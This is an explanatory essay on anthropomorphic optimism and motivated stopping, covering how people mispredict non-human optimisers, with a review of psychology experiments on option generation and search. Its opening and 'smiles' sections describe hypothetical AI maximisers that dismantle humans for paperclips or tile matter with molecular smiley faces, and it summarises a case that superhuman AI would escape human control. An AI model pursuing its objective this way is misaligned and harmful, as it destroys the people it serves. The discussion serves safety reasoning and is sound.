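# Anthropomorphic optimism and motivated stopping in predicting what an alien optimiser would choose

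## The problem of predicting a process that has a different objective

Anthropomorphic optimism is the error of predicting that a non-human process will choose an outcome because it ranks high in human preferences. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the error in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008). The essay is about evolutionary biologists, but he also meant it as a warning about AI.

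Suppose an AI's only objective is for there to be as many paperclips as possible, and it is powerful enough to rearrange the matter on Earth. Arbital's *You can't get more paperclips that way*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, discusses two arguments that such an AI would keep humans alive. The first is that it would keep them as trading partners, because humans can make paperclips and Ricardo's law of comparative advantage implies that two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. The second is that it would keep them as advisers, because their varied life experience might one day yield a useful suggestion. Trade with humans would produce some paperclips, and so, in expectation, would their advice. But neither argument gives a reason to think the AI would choose that course over every other, including taking humans apart and building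 better paperclip-makers from their atoms.

### Optimisers, objectives and policies

An optimiser is a process or agent that selects outcomes by how well they score on some objective. It need not have a mind. Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, recalls arriving at the general idea from three examples: human intelligence, natural selection, and a device in a science-fiction story he was writing, which used a physical effect acting across time to force certain outcomes. Each squeezes the future into a narrow region of what was possible. He prefers that description to "achieving goals" because "goal" leads people to picture something that wants, and then to expect other things that accompany wanting, such as second thoughts about whether the goal was worth having.

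A policy is a complete course of action open to an optimiser. For a planning AI, that means everything it would do from now on, including its responses to whatever happens. For natural selection, the nearest equivalent is a heritable behaviour, which spreads or dies out.

The AI in the opening case is a paperclip maximiser, the standard example of a single-objective optimiser. The usual citation for it is Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines it as an agent that outputs whatever action it believes will lead to the most paperclips. More exactly, it scores outcomes only by the number of paperclips, each weighted by how long it lasts, so one paperclip that lasts ten years counts the same as ten that last a year each.

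Since an agent is rarely certain what a policy will lead to, it has to work with expected scores. Write $\pi$ for a policy, $o$ for an outcome and $U(o)$ for the score the objective assigns to that outcome. The expected score of a policy is the average over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

The optimiser then picks the policy with the highest expected score. If $\Pi$ is the set of all policies open to it, the choice is

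$$\pi^{*} = \underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

where "argmax" means "the member of the set for which this quantity is largest". To take invented numbers: a policy that is certain to yield 400 paperclips scores 400, and a policy with an even chance of 1,000 or none scores 500 (assuming all the paperclips last equally long). A paperclip maximiser choosing between them takes the gamble. If a further policy scores 501, the gamble drops out entirely, however respectable 500 looked a moment earlier.

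Human approval appears in this formula only if $U$ includes it. The maximum is over all of $\Pi$, a much larger set than the policies a human predictor has thought of.

Real optimisers only approximate the rule. The paperclip maximiser, as Yudkowsky defines it, acts on its beliefs, which may be wrong, and may compare only the actions whose consequences it has evaluated. Natural selection does not strictly maximise anything. In *Fake Optimization Criteria* (2007), Yudkowsky grants that it is not smart enough to maximise inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, how well an organism passes on copies of its genes, through relatives as well as offspring), though he holds that fitness is the only thing it optimises for. Human minds fit the rule even less well. When a commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* objected that his own mind did not work like this, Yudkowsky replied that he did not think humans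 maximise expected utility either.

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* presents the argmax rule as a fair model of an agent, provided the agent is at least as good as the predictor at finding ways to serve its objective. Such an agent would have spotted any improvement that the predictor can spot. This inference fails for a weak or confused agent, so the rule is much less useful for predicting what that agent will choose.

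An agent can be very intelligent and still pursue something people find pointless, though people who first meet the paperclip maximiser often suspect it of stupidity. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a similar agent that makes tiny titanium cubes. This agent can know everything about happiness and correctly conclude that happiness is not a cube. It has made no error about the world, and it was never trying to work out what is worth pursuing. The single objective is a simplification. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe an agent with a rich set of preferences, most of which it can satisfy with a few stars' worth of energy, that spends everything left over on cubes. The conclusion about the leftover matter is the same.

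People predict each other by imagining themselves in the other person's place, and *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the same supplement, points out that this works to the extent that the two places are alike. Humans have no obvious alternative, since nobody can simulate another brain neuron by neuron. Prediction is harder still when the optimiser is more capable than the predictor. Predicting the exact moves of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would require playing chess as well as it did. Conitzer, who asks by analogy how ants might have aligned humans with ants' interests, observes that nobody can even give examples of the options a more capable optimiser might find, because a human author cannot write down an option that humans could not have dreamed of.

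A weak chess player can be nearly sure that Deep Blue will win without knowing how. Likewise, someone might be confident that a capable paperclip maximiser will end up with a great many paperclips while having little idea how it will get them. A person making the trading-partner argument gets this backwards by confidently predicting one specific policy, which happens to be one that humans like, and paying little attention to how many paperclips it would yield.

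### The open form and the disguised form

Yudkowsky's essay, collected on the site Read the Sequences, describes a hypothetical biologist who predicts that predators with limited prey will evolve to restrain their own breeding, because he would design them that way. This reasoning is openly anthropomorphic, and its one mistake, assuming that evolution will do what he would do, is easy to see.

Once the biologist learns that evolution does not work the way he does, he has lost the only support for his prediction and ought to drop it and start again. Yudkowsky says that in his experience people instead find a reason why natural selection, judged by its own quite different standard, would do the same thing after all. He compares this to an argument on a page with the conclusion on the bottom line. The person erases everything above that line and writes a new argument for the same conclusion.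 The prediction is as wrong as before, but the step that made it obviously wrong is no longer visible. Yudkowsky thinks this happened to the biologists who, before the mid-1960s, expected selection between groups to produce restrained predators.

The opening case is an example of the disguised form. The speaker argues entirely about paperclips, using economics that is sound in its own field, and never claims that the AI will spare humans because the speaker would. A reader who sees only the finished argument can't tell whether the speaker used it to reach the conclusion or came up with it afterwards.

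A bad motive can lead a person to a true belief, but Yudkowsky argues that it does so unreliably. On his account, an optimist ranks the possibilities by personal preference and then reports one near the top as a forecast. The process being predicted does not select by that ranking, so there is no reason for the forecast to match the outcome, whatever rationalisations came in between. This seems right if the person would have kept the conclusion even if the rationalisations had failed, but outsiders can seldom check that. An argument that may disguise a preference therefore still has to be judged on its merits, by asking whether the policy would really score highest. The diagnosis mostly helps to explain why so many weak arguments of this kind seem convincing to the people who make them.

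The one firsthand account comes from Yudkowsky, who describes how, in 2001, he met each challenge to his plans for AI with a new justification for the same plan. When he finally looked at what his 1997 design would have done, he concluded that it would have turned everything in its reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run, and wiped out humanity in the process. He had missed this for six years. His account is useful because people rarely record how they kept a conclusion while changing their reasons for it. But he wrote it from memory years later, while arguing for the general idea, and he warns that he is unsure of the order of events.

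### The error in four steps

Put together, these sources describe a sequence:

1. A pleasing policy comes to mind. The predictor wonders what the optimiser might do and thinks of something a human would be glad to see it do. Call this policy $\pi_1$.
2. The predictor finds that $\pi_1$ serves the objective. Usually it does, at least a little.
3. The search ends. The predictor does not go on to ask whether some less pleasant policy, $\pi_2$, would score higher.
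4. The predictor defends the choice. If someone else brings up $\pi_2$, the predictor looks for reasons why it would not work so well after all.

In *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* (2007), Yudkowsky had already described motivated stopping, which is ending a search for options or evidence early because the current best answer is welcome. Motivated continuation is prolonging a search because the current best answer is unwelcome. His example is house-hunting. Real buyers do not receive a fixed list of ten houses to rank, so they must decide when they have seen enough, and that decision is as open to bias as the ranking.

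Arbital gives the example of an employee who argues that a raise would be good for the company. The boss replies that the company might gain more by spending the money on computers, and the employee immediately starts to believe that computers are overrated. The boss can refuse the raise, and the employee learns from the refusal. Nobody has yet watched a paperclip maximiser ignore a clever argument, so a person who believes that argument gets no such correction.

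The sequence probably feels like honest reasoning because the predictor checks whether the policy serves the objective and correctly finds that it does. But predicting the argmax requires a harder check, which is whether any other available policy serves the objective better.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a machine-learning researcher who helped develop recurrent neural networks, proposed giving advanced AI the single objective of finding simple explanations for what it observes. He argued that such an AI would protect humans, because humans produce science and art, and both are tied to simplicity. *Taking the AI's Perspective*, also from the book's supplement, accepts that keeping human scientists and artists around would partly serve this objective. But in a question session in 2009, Yudkowsky had put a rival policy to Schmidhuber. The AI could build huge numbers of devices that generate complicated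 data from a short seed, then reveal the seeds, and so gain many simple explanations without involving humans. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that Schmidhuber stopped looking because the answer was pleasant, but he may not have thought of the devices. The forecast would be equally wrong either way, though the remedy might differ.

Sometimes people start with the conclusion they prefer, that humans survive and do well, before searching for any policies, and then look for a reason why the objective requires it. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, from the same supplement, collects several arguments that seem to follow this pattern, each reaching the same conclusion from a different objective. In one, an AI with a taste for beauty would keep humans because they make art. In another, an AI that cares about truth and curiosity, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as the stated plan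 of Elon Musk's company xAI, would keep humans because they produce truths and are interesting. In a third, which Yudkowsky and Soares invented to show how easy such arguments are to make, an AI that loved symmetry might keep humans because their bodies are symmetrical.

That pattern is suspicious but not conclusive. Different people made these arguments, so the pattern cannot show the order in which any one person reasoned. Some policies also do follow from many different objectives. These are called convergent instrumental strategies, and the usual example is acquiring resources, which the best plans for most objectives would include. "It would do this whatever its objective" can therefore be a good argument, but only if the best plan for each objective includes the policy. Nobody in these examples has shown that for "keep humans free and flourishing".

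### Where the idea comes from

Yudkowsky published the main pieces within about a year on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. The post on motivated stopping appeared in October 2007, and *Fake Optimization Criteria* followed that November. The November post begins by observing that people can argue from practically any goal to practically any action. Detecting this requires a case where the true implications of an objective are known, which human politics never provides. Yudkowsky chose evolution because its objective is a single known quantity and its results can be inspected. In *Fake Fake Utility Functions*, he explains that he also wanted readers to become somewhat familiar with evolution, to loosen their human assumptions before he turned to other non-human optimisers. *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, published in August 2008, combined the two ideas that people's searches favour options they find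 pleasing and that people then rationalise the results.

Arbital's paperclip entry came later. It is undated, but contributors were revising the companion entry on the paperclip maximiser between July 2015 and March 2017, so the paperclip entry probably dates from the same period. It moved the discussion from biology to AI and reduced it to a comparison between two policies. The 2025 book brought the argument to a general audience as part of a case, summarised by AI Frontiers (2025), that building superhuman AI would by default end in humans losing control of it.

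## Which strategies come to mind, and which do not

### The brain as a generator of solutions

Anyone predicting what an optimiser will do has to start from a list of candidate policies, and nobody can list them all. In an essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky explains how candidates get onto the list, starting with ordinary problem-solving. A person with a problem wants a solution that ranks high in their own preferences. There are usually far too many possible solutions to go through, so the brain, as Yudkowsky describes it, searches directly for those the person would rank high and never formulates most of the others.

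Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine belonging to a tribe that will soon run short of resources. You might propose that each couple stop at one child until the shortage has passed. He claims it would never occur to you that everyone should have as many children as possible and then hunt and eat one another's, especially the girls, so you would not even need to reject the idea. Nor would you think of dealing with the shortage by hopping everywhere on one leg or chewing off your own toes.

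Hopping on one leg does nothing about the shortage and would score badly on nearly any objective, so failing to think of it does not make a prediction worse. Eating other families' children does relieve the shortage, and it ranks low for the tribe only because of what the tribe cares about. An optimiser with different goals may rank it near the top. Yudkowsky argues that genes for breeding as much as possible and eating others' daughters would quickly replace genes for voluntary restraint. In one laboratory experiment, beetles did evolve to eat eggs and larvae.

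Different optimisers also search through options in different orders. A human thinks of birth limits almost at once and may never think of cannibalism. Natural selection works on whatever heritable variation mutation supplies, and Yudkowsky thinks the two behaviours are about equally simple as mutations. So how easily a human thinks of a policy is a poor guide to how soon another process would find it.

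Suppose $S$ is the short list of policies that the predictor thinks of. Even a predictor who then compares them perfectly, using the optimiser's own objective, can do no better than to name

$$\hat{\pi} = \underset{\pi \in S}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi]$$

The optimiser chooses from the full set $\Pi$, so the prediction is right only if the highest-scoring policy in $\Pi$ is also in $S$. Comparing the members of $S$ more carefully cannot add that policy if it is missing.

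### An AI told to produce smiles

Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* applies this idea to people who propose objectives for AI. Someone suggests "produce smiles", reasoning that people smile when they are happy, so the AI will make people happy. That policy would produce some smiles. Giving people regular doses of heroin would produce more, and turning all the matter within reach into tiny molecular smiley faces would produce more still. According to Arbital, J. Storrs Hall's book *Beyond AI* and a separate computer science paper both proposed using pictures or video of smiling faces to teach an AI which outcomes are good. (Whether such an AI would count a molecular smiley face as a smile depends on exactly what it learned from the pictures.)

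Arbital presents its list of causes as speculation. If readers do not yet think that missing the alternative is a mistake, it advises them to settle that question first. This seems right, because an explanation of why people might make an error is not evidence that they have made one.

Some strategies may not come to mind because, as Yudkowsky proposes, people filter out options they would not welcome. A person struggling with a stuck jar does not think of dynamite. People may also filter out strange options. They rarely solve problems with tiny molecular objects, so they do not consider such solutions. Strange options need not be unpleasant. The data-generating devices that Yudkowsky described to Schmidhuber are not horrible, but they are unlike anything people normally build. According to Arbital, the best policy for a simple objective will quite often be strange. If the objective counts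 smiles and ignores their size, the AI scores highest by making each one very small, and few generalisations from everyday life hold at that extreme.

The remaining causes operate after someone has thought of a pleasing policy. People may take "this helps" to mean "this is best", or argue for the policy as they would when persuading another person. Arbital also describes the "apple pie problem". If the proposed objective is something good, such as freedom or apple pie, denying that it should be an AI's only objective can sound like criticising it. The person proposing it may not notice that they are using their other values to rule out all the terrible ways of getting more apple pie.

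Arbital raises a serious objection to the filter on unwelcome options, which seems to rule out too much. If people could think only of policies they like, chess players could not look for an opponent's best move, but they do this all the time. Arbital suggests that taking another agent's perspective may be a separate mental step that turns the filter off, and that people with warm feelings about an AI may skip it. The step may also work for only some goals. People can easily imagine an opponent who wants them to lose, or an AI that hates humans, but our ancestors never had to deal with anyone who wanted to cover the world in tiny smiles.

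This version of the account predicts that people miss the unpleasant options no human rival would want, though I don't think it predicts that they miss every unpleasant option. That makes it more plausible but harder to test, because a defender can say that a step was skipped whenever someone misses an option and completed whenever someone thinks of one.

### Experiments on what people consider

The relevant experiments are about everyday human problems. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) tested whether people treat immoral acts as impossible before they have had time to think. In one story, described in a blog post by Phillips (2017), Josh's car breaks down on the way to the airport. Participants judged whether it was possible for him to hail a taxi, fix the car by banging on it, teleport, sneak onto public transport, or sell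 the car for a ride. The stories included 144 such actions in total, which were ordinary, improbable, physically impossible, immoral or irrational. Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the others had time to reflect.

Phillips writes in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (TheScienceBreaker) that hurried participants called immoral and irrational acts impossible almost 40% of the time. *Me, steal?* (Harvard Gazette, 2017) puts the rate for immoral acts alone at up to half for hurried participants and a quarter for the others.

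Haste made no real difference to people's answers about ordinary actions, which suggests that it didn't simply make them answer at random. Random answering would have pushed the percentages for all actions towards 50. A later study from Phillips's laboratory, *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, found the same pattern with 192 people and 240 actions. Other participants answered five moral questions about the same actions, such as whether each was acceptable or should be done. For immoral actions, the average correlation between the answers to different questions was 0.83 when people hurried and 0.23 when they reflected. Random answering would have lowered the correlation under time pressure. *The moral landscape of war* (Watkins and Brandt, 2019) also replicated the original effect.

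The effect looks real, but in these studies the experimenters supplied the actions and participants only judged them. People who write about what an AI will do have much longer than 1.5 seconds to judge a policy, though the extra time is of little use if nobody has suggested that policy.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues, in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, come closer to testing Yudkowsky's account, because their participants had to produce the options themselves. They ran nine experiments with 3,972 people in the United States. One group imagined having just had dental surgery, with instructions to avoid seeds, moist food and anything that needed much chewing. They chose something to cook for dinner, then listed every food that had crossed their minds. They rated 66% of the listed foods above the midpoint for how much they liked them in general,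 but only 49% above it for how well they suited the restrictions. Of the foods they finally chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability. How much people liked a food in general had much more influence on whether they thought of it than on whether they then chose it.

In another version, participants planned a meal for a friend on crutches who had an allergy and some dislikes, knowing they would not eat any of it themselves. Of the tasks in these experiments, this comes closest to serving someone else's objective. Among the 90 people whose answers Morris and colleagues analysed, the participant's own general tastes were still a much better predictor of which foods came to mind than the friend's needs were (standardised coefficients of 0.57 and 0.17), although participants then made their choice based on the friend's needs.

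Morris and colleagues also asked people to name the meal they would *least* want someone to cook for them. Liked foods came to mind during this task over six times as readily as disliked foods did when people named the meal they would most want. This may be partly because people know more foods they like than foods they dislike. A version in which the experimenters assigned arbitrary point values to the names of months avoided this problem and gave a result in the same direction. The researchers call this result preliminary because they collected the data on two occasions and only one set was statistically significant by itself.

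I think these results support a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's. They show that high-value options come to mind more often, whereas he describes options that never come to mind. The size of the effect also varies between people. Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2018), in *Value-guided choice sets support efficient planning*, taught 300 people point values for fourteen words and then had them pick words by an unrelated rule, such as which had the most vertical lines in its letters. Among the 205 people they analysed, the old point values contributed on average 17% of the weight on which words people considered, and about half the participants showed little influence. In the experiments with months, the very worst options also came to mind somewhat more often than middling ones, perhaps because very bad options are memorable.

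### Common and good at the same time

*What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Bensinger and colleagues, 2018) describes a close counterpart to Arbital's two filters, on bad options and on strange ones. One group of 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal amount for 40 everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Another 100 people typed the first number that came to mind. The typical first number fell between the average and the ideal for 26 of the 40 quantities, compared with about a third expected by chance.

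They then invented a hobby called "flubbing" to control what people knew about it. Four hundred participants saw how many minutes each of 100 people had flubbed in a week, with a health grade for each amount. Some learned that flubbing was healthy and others that it was harmful, but the minutes did not depend on this. The first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes when flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was harmful. Participants' estimates of the average they had seen differed much less, at 49 and 41.

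The model that fitted best multiplied how common an amount was by how good it was:

$$P(x \text{ comes to mind}) \propto \text{Stat}(x) \times \text{Ideal}(x) + C$$

Here $\text{Stat}(x)$ is the frequency of amount $x$, $\text{Ideal}(x)$ is its goodness, and $C$ is a small constant. A model that added the two instead of multiplying them fitted the data worse. Because the two are multiplied, an option that is rare enough or bad enough will seldom come to mind, however well it scores on the other measure. Molecular smiley faces score badly on both. Minutes spent on an invented hobby are very different from an AI's policies, but Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019), in *How we know what not to think*, similarly concluded from a review of research across the cognitive sciences that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable.

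The first thing that comes to mind can differ from what a person would predict. *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (2025) found that, under a positive framing, information about what was good affected first thoughts at every age, but affected predictions of a random sample only among six- and seven-year-olds. Under a negative framing, it affected neither. Adults can apparently set their first thought aside when they know the question is about frequency. I doubt this helps much with an optimiser that nobody has built, since there are no frequencies to use.

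### Projecting one's own preferences onto others

People also use themselves as a guide when they predict what others will choose. In the best-known finding, the false consensus effect, people overestimate how many others share their beliefs and preferences (Ross, Greene and House, 1977). In a typical test, participants make a choice and estimate the percentage of people who would choose the same. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *The "false consensus effect"*, lists a single replication, a successful one by the Many Labs 2 project in 2018.

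People may overestimate how many others share their choice even when they have no wish to make that choice look normal. If that wish caused the overestimate, the effect should be stronger when people choose first and estimate afterwards, but FORRT's textbook chapter *False Consensus Effect* reports that a 1985 meta-analysis by Mullen and colleagues found no evidence of this. A person who expects an AI to share human tastes may likewise be projecting a preference without any wish to defend it.

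Your own choice is a sample of one from human choices, so it is reasonable to use it as evidence of what other people will choose, as long as you don't give it too much weight. It is evidence of what a non-human optimiser will choose only if there is some reason to think that the two of you choose alike.

The bias in which options come to mind should carry over to non-human cases more directly, because it comes from the predictor. The meal for a friend suggests that knowing someone else's requirements only partly redirects the search, and a friend's requirements are much easier to imagine than a paperclip maximiser's. However, in Medical Xpress' *The impossibility of immorality* (2017), Phillips and Cushman suggest that people may have a second way of thinking, without the moral constraint, for considering what others might do to them. People might use it for an AI they regard as a possible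 threat but not for one they regard as a colleague. That would fit Arbital's remark about warm feelings, but it is a conjecture based on experiments that did not involve AI.

### When a short list is good enough

One could object that there is nothing wrong with a limited search, since no one has time for any other kind. Simulations back this up for ordinary decisions. In the 2018 model from Phillips and colleagues, the chance of drawing option $i$ for the short list is

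$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta Q_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta Q_j}}$$

where $Q_i$ is how good the option has been in the past and $\beta$ sets how strongly that counts. Each simulated agent drew 10 options out of 1,000 in this way, worked out how good those 10 were in the present situation, and chose among them. When past and present value had a correlation of 0.75, these agents earned almost twice as much as agents that went by past value alone, and came close to agents that evaluated all 1,000 options. Morris and colleagues added a time cost for each option considered. With 1,000 options and correlations between 0.25 and 0.75, the best length for the list was between 2 and 12, and evaluating everything was never the best approach.

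All of this depends on how well past value predicts present value. In the 2018 simulations, agents with short lists did poorly when the correlation was weak. For someone predicting an optimiser, "present value" means the score on the optimiser's objective, while the list still reflects what has been good for humans. If the two are unrelated, a list of 10 policies out of 1,000 has a 1% chance of including the one that scores highest. The chance is lower if the highest-scoring policies tend to be ones people find horrible or bizarre.

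Near misses also matter more in prediction than in choice. A diner who orders the second-best dish on the menu loses very little, but a forecaster who names the optimiser's second-best policy has predicted wrongly, and the policy the optimiser does choose may lead to a completely different world. The simulations measured earnings, which remain high when a choice is close to the best, so even the good result at a correlation of 0.75 does not show that a short list would be good enough for prediction.

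Morris and colleagues also say that they are not modelling one-time decisions, such as where to go to college. They had in mind repeated choices like what to have for dinner, where time spent thinking about one meal leaves less time for the next. Deciding what objective to give a very powerful AI is much more like choosing a college, and a few extra weeks spent looking for unpleasant or peculiar policies would be a small loss by comparison.

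## Why the search stops at a pleasing answer

A predictor whose first ideas are all pleasing could still reach the right answer by continuing to search. Yudkowsky's 2007 post on motivated stopping, collected on Read the Sequences, is about the decision to stop searching. He gives the example of a house buyer who, as she views houses, reconsiders how close to work she needs to live and how much she is willing to pay, so her standard for a good enough house changes during the search.

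That leaves room for a hidden motive, either to stop at a welcome answer or to keep searching past an unwelcome one (motivated continuation). Yudkowsky gives a warning sign for each. The sign of motivated stopping is that you have reached a comfortable conclusion while there is plenty of evidence you could still gather quickly and easily. For example, you might have skipped an obvious website or not spent even five minutes trying to think of something better. The sign of motivated continuation is that the evidence leans in a way you dislike, and you put off doing anything uncomfortable until you have more evidence, which you know is expensive and can't be gathered soon.

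Yudkowsky's example of continuation is R. A. Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, who insisted that nobody had shown that smoking causes lung cancer. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the habit and the disease. He was a smoker and a paid consultant to tobacco firms. Yudkowsky says only that the job may have given Fisher a hidden motive, and this caution is right, because an honest statistician could have raised the same hypothesis. The signs are reasons to re-examine a search, but they don't prove bad motives.

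Yudkowsky modelled his pair of terms on a distinction by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* (Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, 2002) describes it as two questions. People in effect ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" of one they dislike. The first standard is easier to meet, because nearly every claim has something in its favour and nearly all evidence has some flaw. Gilovich's distinction is about how good the evidence has to be, while Yudkowsky's is about how long people look, but a person with an easier standard will usually meet it sooner.

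### Good enough, or welcome

People can stop searching early without wishing for a particular answer. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) summarises the economist Herbert Simon's account of satisficing, in which people form an idea of how good an option they should find and stop at the first one that meets it. This saves time and often works well for choosing a house or a dinner.

A simplified rule can cover both explanations. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be the candidates in the order in which a person thinks of them, and let $s(x)$ be how well a candidate seems to do the job. The person stops at the first $x_n$ for which

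$$s(x_n) \ \ge\ a - b\,w(x_n)$$

Here $a$ is the standard for "good enough", $w(x)$ is how welcome the candidate is (negative if unwelcome), and $b$ is how strongly the wish shifts that standard. If $b$ is zero, this is plain satisficing. Suppose $a$ is 10 and two candidates, one pleasant and one unpleasant, both score 8. A satisficer rejects both and keeps looking. Someone whose wishes move the standard by 3 points requires a score of 7 from the pleasant candidate and 13 from the unpleasant one, so they would stop at the pleasant one but keep looking after the unpleasant one.

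Satisficing predicts that two equally adequate answers will end the search equally often, whichever one people would prefer. The other explanation predicts that people will stop sooner after a welcome answer than after an equally adequate unwelcome one. Satisficing also predicts that people will search longer when they have a stronger reason to be accurate, because they will raise $a$.

Both explanations can lead someone predicting an optimiser to the same mistake. If pleasing policies tend to come to mind first, as the experiments on meals suggest, a satisficer will usually stop at one simply because it is the first adequate policy they find. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter would have to change the order in which policies come to mind. Someone who thought of an adequate but unpleasant policy first would stop there if they were only satisficing, but would keep looking if they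 wanted a pleasing answer.

### Estimates that stop too soon

Some evidence for satisficing comes from research on anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number that a person has already considered. In an example from Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic*, people asked when George Washington was elected president mostly start from 1776, a date they already know, and adjust upwards, but not far enough. Epley and Gilovich (2006), in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, concluded from two sets of experiments that these adjustments fall short because people stop once they reach a plausible value. Simmons et al. (2010) describe the process as a loop in which people test an estimate, adjust it if it doesn't seem good enough, and test again. Because most people find a wide range of values plausible, they tend to stop at the edge of that range nearest their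 starting point.

Later work has weakened this account. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two replications of the 2006 paper, one failed and one mixed. The failed one found evidence that warning people about the bias does not change how far they adjust from a starting value they came up with themselves. The mixed one found that anchoring was robust but that the factors supposed to strengthen or weaken it were doubtful. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), tested a more basic prediction. If people move away from the anchor step by step, those with less time should end up closer to it. Four studies with 898 participants did not confirm this. Röseler and colleagues recommend discarding the current version of the model but still consider adjustment the most promising kind of explanation.

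A rival explanation, from *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018), is that people may stay near the anchor because a larger adjustment feels too extreme. In one of the paper's studies, participants adjusted less after considering whether the answer lay within a smaller distance of the anchor. Something similar might happen when a person starts from what a human would do and tries to imagine a less human policy. Molecular smiley faces are very far from ordinary smiles, and a person might give up well before reaching them. This is a guess, since the studies were about numbers.

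Even the original account would apply only loosely to predictions about an optimiser. *Are adjustments insufficient?*, a 2004 paper, found that people adjust from a starting value when they produced it themselves and know it is close but wrong. A predictor who has just thought of a pleasing policy usually doesn't know it is wrong, so they may never start adjusting.

### Experiments that vary what people hope for

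In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez published the best-known experiments on stopping at a welcome answer. According to Daniel Gilbert's summary, reprinted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants that they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a paper strip and waited to see whether it turned green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants hoping for green waited much longer before accepting the result than those hoping not to see it.

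In another experiment, participants read unflattering information about a student, one card at a time, until they reached a firm conclusion about the student's intelligence. Those who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while those who liked the student read more, apparently hoping to find something that would let them be kind.

Both results fit the idea that people's wishes change how much evidence they require, but people may also check a result because it surprises them. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, point out that a patient may seek a second opinion about a terrible diagnosis because the disease is rare and the diagnosis therefore seems unlikely. Surprise could also explain the paper strip result, since a healthy student has good reason to doubt a sign of a dangerous deficiency even if the news isn't upsetting.

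Gesiarz and colleagues designed a game to separate what people wanted from what was likely. Their 84 participants watched televisions and telephones pass along a conveyor belt and judged whether they were in a factory that made mostly televisions or one that made mostly telephones. They could watch for as long as they liked, and they gained points for a correct judgement and lost points for a wrong one. Each participant had also "invested" in one kind of factory. They earned a bonus if they were in that kind and lost points if they were in the other, whatever they answered, so believing they were in the better factory gained them nothing.

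Participants nevertheless watched fewer items before concluding that they were in the factory they hoped for, and needed a smaller share of the items to support it. They mistook an unwanted factory for a wanted one 31% of the time and made the opposite mistake 25% of the time. A second study with 92 people showed the same pattern.

Gesiarz and colleagues then fitted a model in which evidence pushes a running total towards one of two limits, and the person answers on reaching either. The best version had two biases. The total started slightly nearer the welcome limit, at 0.512 where 0.5 would be neutral, and it moved faster when the participant was in the factory they wanted. The researchers interpret the faster movement as people giving more weight to welcome evidence. If so, advice to think for longer may not help. More evidence would tend to correct people who only started out leaning towards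 the welcome answer, but it may not correct them if they also give welcome evidence too much weight.

*Fishing for Good News* (Chen and Heese, 2026) reports the most informative experiment for comparing the two explanations, because it included people with no personal stake in the answer. Each of 496 participants chose between two options without knowing which one would cost another participant €4. For 250 of them, one option also paid the chooser an extra €1.25 and had a 35% chance of being the harmless one. The other 246 received nothing extra either way.

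Before choosing, participants could have a computer draw balls from a box. A white ball made the paying option more likely to be harmless, so Chen and Heese call white balls good news and black balls bad news. They use the same labels for people without a stake, for whom neither colour was better. The computer showed the exact probabilities after each draw. Drawing was free, and a person could draw 100 balls in half a minute and be almost certain of the answer.

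People without a stake still drew a median of only five balls, and 27% of them chose the harmful option. All seven who kept drawing until the computer showed certainty avoided harming anyone. The participants without a stake had no reason to prefer either answer, so their early stopping looks like satisficing, though boredom or impatience would look much the same.

A stake then changed where people stopped. Chen and Heese required some participants to draw at least one ball. These are the percentages of them who stopped immediately afterwards:

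| First ball | No personal stake | One option pays extra |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | 3% | 21% |
| Bad news | 12% | 7% |

People without a stake stopped more often after bad news, as satisficing predicts. A black ball lowered the chance that the first option was harmless from 35% to about 26%, which made the choice clearer, while a white ball raised it to about 45%, which is close to even odds. People with a stake stopped more often after a white ball, even though it left them less certain, because it favoured the option that paid them.

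Over the whole sequence of draws, having a stake made people 25% less likely to stop at any given point if they had seen more bad news than good. It made them 15% more likely to stop if they had seen more good news, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. The experiment therefore found both motivated stopping and motivated continuation, on top of a general tendency to stop early.

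The biased search did not clearly make things worse for other people. Participants with a stake chose the harmful option 32% of the time, compared with 27% for those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and Heese estimated that the 32% would have been 38% if participants with a stake had gathered information as the others did. A selfish motive led them to keep looking after bad news, when a satisficer would have stopped, and some of what they found changed their minds. Motivated continuation can therefore improve a search that would otherwise have been too short.

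### Whether people look for the evidence that could refute them

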